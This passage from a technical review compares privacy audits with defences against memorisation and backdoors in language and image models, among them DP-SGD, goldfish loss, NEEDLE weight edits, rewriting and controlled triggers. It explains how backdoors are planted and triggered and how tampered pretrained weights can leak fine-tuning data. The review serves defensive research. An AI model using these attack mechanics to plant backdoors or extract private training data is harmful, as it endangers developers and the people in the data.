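| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| No noise | 4.54 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

All these models had a training accuracy of 96–98%. With widely varying starting weights, the bound for an unprotected model was lower than the bound for a model with ε = 1 and fixed starting weights. The variation hides the planted example from this test, but it doesn't strengthen the theoretical guarantee, which has to hold for any starting weights. An auditor should therefore keep the starting weights fixed. Doing so is also realistic for fine-tuning, where an attacker who knows which public model the developer used knows most of the starting weights.

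### Audits of language models

Nobody can train a large language model a thousand times for an audit. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces how researchers moved to audits that need only one training run. The auditor prepares many independent examples, tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data, and later guesses the results of the tosses from the finished model. Under ε-privacy, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so a higher success rate implies a larger ε.

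Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*. They describe their audit of private language model training as the first to find a useful bound from the final model alone. Earlier researchers had planted sequences of random tokens, but Panda and colleagues ended some of their planted texts with a new token, added to the vocabulary only for the audit. The weights for that token receive a distinctive update only if the planted text is in the training data, and the developer can delete those weights afterwards.

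In one audit, GPT-2 was fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 4. Planted texts with new tokens gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.77 across four settings, at 99% confidence, while those with random tokens gave 0. The best single result was about 1. The difference was also large without noise. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the auditor identified 49.6% of the best planted texts that were in the training data, with 1% false alarms, against 4.2% for the earlier kind.

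These audits can still miss a lot. Panda and colleagues made 100 guesses per audit, so the bound could not have exceeded 2.99 even if every guess had been right. The audit also failed when the model was trained on each planted text about once, although the theoretical ε was still 4. The bound was 0.53 when the model was trained on each text about ten times, and 0.66 at about a hundred times. Large language models are trained on most of their text only a few times, so a bound of zero for such a model is weak evidence that the noise works.

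Audits of image classifiers leave a similar gap. *UniAud* (2025) reports that, for a theoretical ε of 4, the best earlier audit using only the final model gave a lower bound of about 1.3. White-box audits, which also use the weights from during training, reach about 2.2 but need around a thousand more training runs. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found that specially optimised images raised the bounds at larger values of ε but helped less consistently at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal that the audit measures. Audits are therefore better at exposing weak protection than at confirming strong protection.

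*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) shows that an audit can also miss weak protection. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on Enron emails with a noise multiplier of 1/256, which is too low to give a meaningful privacy guarantee in practice. They compared five older kinds of planted text, including random tokens, real emails and rare pairs of tokens, with emails that a language model had written at a high temperature. These generated emails are unusual enough to stand out but similar enough to ordinary text for the model to learn.

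Mitchell and colleagues treated a μ above 1.35 as worrying. At that level, an attacker can identify 75% of the planted texts with a 25% false alarm rate. The new emails exceeded this threshold, but all five older kinds of planted text stayed below it. A developer who had tested with any of the older kinds would have accepted a noise level that protects very little.

The best temperature depended on the attack and on how many weights the fine-tuning could change, so an auditor should try several. Because the emails are invented, the auditor can also plant each one many times, without exposing anyone, to test whether the noise protects repeated information. Mitchell and colleagues planted 3,000 emails ten times each in their main tests. These made up 6.4% of the training data, which is probably more than a company would want in a model it intends to use.

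The method also works when a company keeps the model private and releases only text the model generated. The auditor fine-tunes a second model on the released text, then tests that model for the planted emails. In tests without DP-SGD, this revealed which emails had been in the original training data, although less reliably than with access to the original model.

Membership inference tests on real training examples have improved too. The simplest test checks whether the model predicts a text unusually well. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 30 combinations of models and data to recognise how fine-tuning changes a model's predictions, then tested it on other models and data.

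On seven transformers, the standard kind of language model, the new test identified 37.5% of the fine-tuning texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the simple test identified 3.6%. Detection at a low false-alarm rate matters because an attack that is hardly better than guessing on average can still be dangerous for a few people. The new test needs the original base model and the full list of token probabilities, and Ilić and colleagues did not try it on pretraining data.

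### What tampered starting weights can reveal

When audits find an ε of about 1 and the theory allows 4, it is risky to conclude that the theory is too pessimistic and that a larger ε would be safe. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) consider an attacker who publishes a pretrained model with tampered weights, waits for someone to fine-tune it with DP-SGD, and then only queries the finished model. In their experiments on image networks with mostly frozen weights, the measured leakage came close to the theoretical upper bound.

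The guarantee still holds in this case, but it may allow a lot of leakage. At ε = 8, an attacker who starts with even odds may guess correctly whether an example was in the data up to 99.97% of the time. At ε = 1, the limit is 73%, even with tampered weights. Feng and Tramèr conclude that values of ε above about 8, which at least one production system has used, are unsafe if the developer does not trust the model's supplier.

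A low audit result on honest weights therefore doesn't justify accepting a large ε, because it shows only that one attack failed on one set of starting weights. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* found that DP-SGD with ε = 100 greatly reduced data theft through a backdoor, but this result calls for the same caution because the attack wasn't designed to exploit everything the privacy guarantee allows.

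Feng and Tramèr also recovered whole images and sentences from models fine-tuned without DP-SGD. They did not test LoRA, and their tampering reduced the models' accuracy somewhat. In a separate paper, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers provide checksums, short codes that show whether someone has altered a file. A checksum exposes a tampered copy of a well-known model but does not help if the original publisher is the attacker.

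### Measuring what an image generator has memorised

Most tests of image generators produce many pictures and look for copies. If no copy appears, the model may still have memorised the image and simply not have produced it on those tries. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SolidMark*, propose a test for individual images:

1. Before training, add a grey border to each image, with a brightness chosen at random.
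2. Train the model on the bordered images.
3. Give the model a training image and its caption without the border, and have it fill the border in.
4. Compare the average brightness of the new border with the original value.

The brightness cannot be predicted from the image's content, so a model that reproduces the brightness very accurately and more often than chance must have memorised which brightness goes with which content. A border of four pixels is enough, and the developer can crop it from generated pictures.

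Kriplani and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 bordered images and retested four ways of changing the prompt, including random tokens and noise in its embedding. An earlier study found that these changes lowered a copying score by 4% to 16%. Using SolidMark, Kriplani and colleagues saw no meaningful reduction in the number of memorised images, which changed by −6.6% to +5.5%.

They suggest that the prompt hardly matters once the model has the picture itself. So the copying score measures what a user gets from a prompt, while SolidMark measures what the weights still contain.

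The SolidMark result is also less conclusive than it looks, because the model can match a border's brightness by luck. If brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a guess falls within 0.1 of the right value about a fifth of the time, or for about 1,000 of 5,000 images. On a model fine-tuned in the same way, 1,085 images counted as memorised at this tolerance, so even a perfect defence could have lowered the count by only about 8%. At a tolerance of 0.005, the count was 68, and luck would give about 50.

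SolidMark works better when memorisation is strong. When the training set contained five copies of an image, each with its own border, the model matched at least one border within 0.005 for 36% of images, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A developer should therefore use a strict tolerance and measure the rate of chance matches on images not in the training set. The test only works for images that had a border during training, so a developer cannot use it on a model that someone else has already trained.

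### Signs of a false success

Several patterns in published or internal results suggest that a defence has only appeared to work:

- The test covers only rare texts, which is probably why Google found no memorisation in VaultGemma and Diwan and colleagues did. A better test plants texts at several frequencies, such as 1, 10, 50 and 250 copies, and reports the result for each.
- The test covers only one trigger. SampDetox, for instance, removed some triggers from the ImageNette photographs but left another almost fully effective. Testers should vary the trigger's size, visibility and position as well as the number of poisoned examples, and report the worst result next to the average.
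- Accuracy disappears along with the attack. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has an attack success rate of only 10%, but it is useless. To make a fair comparison, Mitchell and colleagues trained their noisy model for 2,700 steps, against about 1,200 with clipping alone, until both predicted unseen emails about as well as a model trained without either.
- The test is older than the defence. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, examined a defence that adjusts the fine-tuning of an image generator when it detects memorisation. It reduced the score of an older membership test from 0.89 to 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5. A new test, which starts generation from noise that carries traces of the image in question, fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. With 1% false alarms, the older test identified 2% of the training images after the defence, and the new one identified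 18%.

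## How noise compares with defences that do not use it

Developers can defend against memorisation and backdoors without adding noise, by cleaning the training data, changing what the model learns from it, repairing the finished model or checking its outputs. Unlike differential privacy, none of these methods limits the influence of every example. But several reduce accuracy much less than DP-SGD does, and some work against text that recurs often or large numbers of poisoned examples, where noise is weakest.

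### Removing duplicates

The simplest measure is to keep only one copy of each repeated passage in the training data. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) cites work in which removing exact duplicates greatly reduced memorisation and improved the model's performance on later tasks. The developer also saves the compute needed to train on the copies.

An exact search misses copies that differ by a few words, and *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) points out that such near-duplicates are common in large data sets. Repeated personal details are even harder to catch this way, because one email address can appear in many otherwise unrelated messages. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* tests deleting examples with repeated addresses, and proposes an alternative that reduces the repetition but keeps the examples.

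Repetition in the training data only partly explains what a model leaks. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on hospital discharge summaries and found that how often a name occurred in them explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it.

Removing duplicates combines well with DP-SGD because it strengthens the privacy guarantee for repeated data. With ε = 5 per example, a phone number that occurs 50 times has a total ε of 250, and removing 49 of the copies reduces it to 5. If the search for duplicates misses four of those 49, five copies remain and the total is 25. Removing duplicates does little against a backdoor.

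### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Goldfish loss is a training method that leaves a fixed share of tokens out of the error calculation, so the model receives them as input but does not learn to predict them. The program chooses these tokens using a hash of the preceding ones, so it leaves out the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. If it chose new tokens on each pass, the model would eventually learn them all, just as an image generator would recover an image from endless copies with fresh noise.

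To recite a passage, the model must guess every dropped token. Suppose it has memorised the rest perfectly. If the program drops a share d of the tokens and the model guesses a dropped token with probability g, it gets n tokens in a row right with probability

(1 − d × (1 − g))ⁿ

With a quarter of the tokens dropped and g = 50%, the model completes 50 tokens only 0.13% of the time. With 2% dropped, it completes 50 tokens 61% of the time but 500 tokens only 0.7% of the time. A low rate thus protects books much better than short secrets. At a 2% rate, a five-token phone number has a 90% chance of losing no tokens.

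Experiments confirm the effect on long texts. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on books using Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an output matches the original. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. Goldfish loss dropped only 2% of the tokens from the loss calculation, and benchmark results were as good or better. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model of that name, describes using goldfish loss in pretraining to reduce copyright risk.

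The main drawback is the need for extra training text. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) reports that a model trained with a quarter of the tokens dropped lags behind an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. It catches up once it has learned from the same number of tokens, which takes a third more text. The method also can't erase what a model already knows. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), it kept exact recitation close to the level for unseen text in models with 70 and 405 billion weights, but the larger model's recitation rose slightly, probably because it had memorised the dropped tokens in earlier training.

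Goldfish loss probably does little against backdoors. Poisoned examples put the trigger in different contexts, so the method leaves different tokens out of the training loss in each example. The model can learn the parts of the attacker's output left out of one example from the other examples.

### Memorised noise and memorised backdoors

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared 23 methods on the same small language models. None of the methods adds noise as a defence. In their results, "noise" means a kind of training data that the model should not memorise.

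The test comes from Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*. They trained four-layer models on number sequences that follow a rule, or on Wikipedia text, and altered a small part of the data in one of two ways:

- For noise, they changed random elements of a sequence, such as a 12 to an 11 in 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12. A model has memorised the altered sequence if it continues the unaltered beginning with exactly the altered ending.
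- For a backdoor, they replaced everything after a trigger with one repeated token. A model has memorised it if the trigger produces the repetition.

The table gives some of Zhang and colleagues' results. The first figure in each pair is the share of altered sequences that the model reproduced. The second is accuracy for number sequences and perplexity (lower is better) for text.

| Method | Numbers, noise | Numbers, backdoor | Text, noise | Text, backdoor | Seconds |
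|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% / 97.0% | 99.4% / 96.8% | 17.6% / 57.7 | 100% / 58.5 | – |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 0.2% / 96.8% | 99.9% / 96.7% | 0% / 57.9 | 100% / 90.4 | 239–12,254 |
| Loss truncation | 30.6% / 97.0% | 99.7% / 100% | 0% / 57.9 | 100% / 58.5 | 348–16,080 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected and other data | 0% / 97.2% | 0% / 91.4% | 0% / 51.6 | 0% / 59.2 | 20–1,680 |
| Removing neurons (Hard Concrete) | 0% / 75.0% | 0% / 75.0% | 0% / 57.2 | 100% / 70.9 | 0.2–0.7 |
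| Removing weights (BalancedSubnet) | 0.7% / 92.0% | 0% / 92.0% | 0.8% / 57.1 | 0% / 71.9 | 7–918 |
| Gated steering | 0% / 97.0% | 0% / 96.8% | 0% / 63.1 | 0% / 63.2 | 0.001–0.003 |

Spectral norm regularisation penalises weights that strongly amplify small differences in the input. This discourages a model from memorising randomly altered sequences, because to reproduce one, it has to treat that sequence very differently from almost identical ones. But the model can still learn a backdoor with moderate weights. It does not need to make such fine distinctions, because all the backdoor examples follow one simple rule, that the same token always comes after the trigger.

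Loss truncation skips the examples with the largest errors in each batch. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that models learn backdoors in fewer passes over the training data than they need to learn noise. Backdoor examples therefore soon have small errors, and loss truncation stops skipping them. DP-SGD has a similar weakness against content that many examples share.

Both studies found this contrast for spectral norm regularisation on number sequences. Their results differ on text, where Sakarvadia and colleagues report that the method left 16.5% of both noise and backdoors. Each study gives identical or nearly identical results for text settings that ought to differ, so the number-sequence results are better evidence.

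Fine-tuning removed everything in all four tests, but it used corrected versions of the altered sequences, which a real defender rarely has. BalancedSubnet requires a list of the memorised sequences. It searches for weights that produce them and that the model does not need for other text, then sets those weights to zero.

Zhang and colleagues propose gated steering, which does not change the model's weights. The method compares the model with a reference model trained on less of the memorised text, to find directions in the activations that accompany recitation. During use, it corrects the activations whenever they lie far enough along these directions. The times in the table appear to cover only this correction and not the preparation, so they overstate the method's speed advantage.

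The ranking also depends on who ran the test. Pythia 6.9B, a larger open model, could recite 89.3% of the test passages before treatment. Zhang and colleagues report that it could still recite 86.7% of them after BalancedSubnet and 7.0% after gated steering, which raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2. Sakarvadia and colleagues had reported 6.5% for BalancedSubnet at a perplexity of 22.7, which would make it the better method.

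Gated steering also worked less well when records were repeated more often. When invented personal records appeared three times in the fine-tuning data, steering cut exact reproduction from 77% to 1%, although the model's utility score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. When they appeared eight times, the model still reproduced 84% of them with steering.

### Noise against unlearning and preference training

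Szep and colleagues tested DP-SGD directly against methods without noise. They fine-tuned models on financial texts and two sets of German hospital records, then tried to extract names that occurred in the inputs. They compared private fine-tuning, at ε between 2 and 8, with three other methods:

- Unlearning takes the finished model and lowers the probability of names on a list.
- Regularisation does the same during fine-tuning.
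- Preference training teaches the finished model to prefer passages with the names masked out.

All three need names that someone has already marked in the data, while DP-SGD does not.

On the discharge summaries, DP-SGD cut the number of outputs matching any name in the data by over 60%, more than any other method, but this count includes chance matches. In one test, Llama 3.2 1B produced 1,940 matching names before fine-tuning, when it had never seen the records, and 1,604 afterwards. Models trained with DP-SGD also sometimes repeated themselves, so part of the reduction may come from worse output.

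Unlearning and preference training protected names much better than DP-SGD when the researchers sampled 32 outputs per prompt. They were also easier to tune, whereas results with DP-SGD varied greatly between runs. A model given preference training after DP-SGD at ε = 6 leaked nothing when it always chose the most likely token, but under sampling it leaked more than a model given preference training alone.

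### Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data

A user who downloads a suspect language model can continue training it on clean text. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) removed backdoors from models with up to 6 billion weights using 500 steps of this training, however long the attacker had trained the models. Users who could only write prompts had no comparable defence.

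Later results for fine-tuning on clean data are less encouraging. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion weights, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the attacks still succeeded on average 69% of the time in Gemma 3 and 65% in Qwen3. Clean text does not contain the trigger, so training on it does little to change how a model responds to the trigger.

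If the defender knows the trigger, they can fine-tune the model on ordinary prompts with the trigger added and the correct answers kept. This reduced the attack success rate to 1% or less for eight of the twelve backdoors. It failed for the other four, which inserted a secret key into computer code and still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. The fine-tuning prompts were general instructions, so the model probably did not learn to ignore the trigger when writing code.

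Further training of any kind may cause some of the forgetting. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether learning to ignore known triggers also weakens unknown ones. To account for the effect of further training alone, it includes a control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers.

### Editing the weights

Kim and colleagues propose NEEDLE, which removes a backdoor without training. Like QVec, it changes the weights in a calculated direction and not at random:

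1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and on the same prompts with the trigger.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activations for the ordinary prompts from those for the triggered ones. The difference gives a backdoor direction b.
3. Find the directions along which the model's activations differ between refusing and answering harmful requests.
4. Change the layer's output weights W so that they no longer write anything along b, but still write the same along the refusal directions.

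The basic edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where u is the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions. Without this protection, removing one backdoor from Gemma 3 raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the full method.

NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from about 99% to 1.7% on Gemma 3 and 5.0% on Qwen3, and lowered benchmark scores by less than 1% on average. It removed the code backdoors completely, but for those the researchers had calculated b from coding prompts, so the comparison with fine-tuning on general instructions was uneven. It did worst against a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, where the attack success rate was still as high as 15.5%.

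The defender needs only the weights and some prompts, but must know the trigger and how it enters a prompt. Adding noise to the weights does not require this knowledge, but no experiment has shown that it removes an ordinary backdoor from a language model.

### Rewriting suspect training text

A developer who fine-tunes on other people's data can first have another language model rewrite every example. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) adds a step that looks up similar examples in a collection of safe text and shows them to the rewriting model as a guide. The developer doesn't need to know the backdoor's trigger.

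The tests covered four models and five backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. The times cover rewriting, fine-tuning and generating the test answers for one attack on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Average attack success | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with safe examples | 30.7% | 6.5 |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| CleanGen (replaces suspicious tokens in the output) | 49.0% | 33.7 |
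| CROW (fine-tuning with a penalty on abrupt changes between layers) | 68.6% | 9.2 |
| Quantisation | 71.5% | 4.7 |

Rewriting prompts did not reduce average benchmark scores, but almost a third of the triggered prompts still activated the backdoor. A trigger made of ordinary words can survive a rewrite. Halloran and Bhatt prove that safe examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but their theorem gives no upper limit on how often an attack succeeds.

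The quantisation result also suggests that weak weight noise would not remove these backdoors. Rounding, like weak noise, moves most weights slightly, and it barely reduced the attack success rate.

### Countering with a controlled trigger

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, plant a harmless backdoor of their own to override the attacker's:

1. Add a known trigger to 20–30% of the training examples, and give them new labels that correspond to the old ones. For film reviews, these could be A for negative and B for positive.
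2. Fine-tune the model on the original data and the altered examples together.
3. During use, add the known trigger to every input and accept only the new labels as answers.

The attacker's trigger points to an old label that is no longer valid. The developer needs the training set and control over every input, but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. The attacker's backdoor presumably stays in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the known trigger may still activate it.

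On film reviews, the method reduced the success rate of six attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from almost 100% to between 4% and 11%, while accuracy on clean reviews was around 96%. The lowest of these success rates is slightly above the model's ordinary error rate of about 3%. ONION, an older defence that removes unusual words from the input, left the success rate of three of the attacks at about 94%.

When Waheed and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the same collection of reviews at ε = 8, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time with 1% of the sentences poisoned. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 2% in most of their attacks. The models and triggers differ, but a controlled trigger looks clearly better than noise for a classifier with that much poisoned data. For models that write text, the controlled-trigger method attaches a fixed prefix to the correct answers instead of using new labels.

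### Filtering outputs

A company that keeps its model behind a web service can compare each output with protected text and block any match. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) mentions Bloom filters for this purpose. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set of passages. It never misses a passage in the set, but occasionally matches a passage outside it.

A Bloom filter with a false-alarm rate of one in a million needs about 3.6 bytes per passage. Recording every 50-token stretch of VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens would take up to 47 terabytes, so recording only selected works is more practical. The filter misses a copy with one word changed in every stretch, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

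### What each defence requires

| Defence | What the defender needs | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Control of training | (ε, δ) for each example | Accuracy, computing power |
| Removing duplicates | The training set | None | A search through the data |
| Leaving out tokens | Control of training | None | Up to a third more text if a quarter is dropped |
| Regularisation | Control of training | None | Long training, and backdoors may remain |
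| Clean fine-tuning | Weights and clean data, ideally also the trigger | None | A short training run |
| Removing weights | Weights and the memorised passages | None | Higher perplexity |
| Removing a direction | Weights, prompts and the trigger | None | Very little computing |
| Rewriting | The training set, a second model and safe examples | None against an attack | 38% more time in one test |
| Controlled trigger | The training set and every input | None | 20–30% of examples altered, and a fine-tuning run |
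| Output filter | The protected texts and every output | Blocks exact matches with listed passages | Storage and a check of each output |

A developer who mainly wants to stop a model reciting books may not need noise, because removing duplicates and leaving some tokens out of the training loss can be enough. Goldfish loss, which leaves out tokens in this way, worked on passages that models had seen 128 times and left benchmark scores intact. VaultGemma's guarantee is weak or absent for text repeated that often, and the model does much worse on benchmarks than a similar one trained without noise. The case for DP-SGD is stronger when the aim is to protect short secrets that nobody has listed. Dropping tokens at a low rate usually misses these secrets, and developers can't use unlearning or filters to remove them without knowing what to look for.

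Training fewer weights can improve defences both with and without noise. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that goldfish loss, which adds no noise, reduced memorisation more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, especially when the data contained duplicates. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites similar findings for DP-SGD, which adds noise to gradients. Under strict privacy budgets, training small added modules performed as well as training the whole model, or better.

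Rewriting the training data before private fine-tuning could also help DP-SGD suppress a backdoor. In the film-review tests by Waheed and colleagues, DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor with 67 poisoned sentences but not with 673. If rewriting neutralised nine in ten of the 673, about 67 would remain, and DP-SGD might then suppress the backdoor, though nobody appears to have tested this combination.
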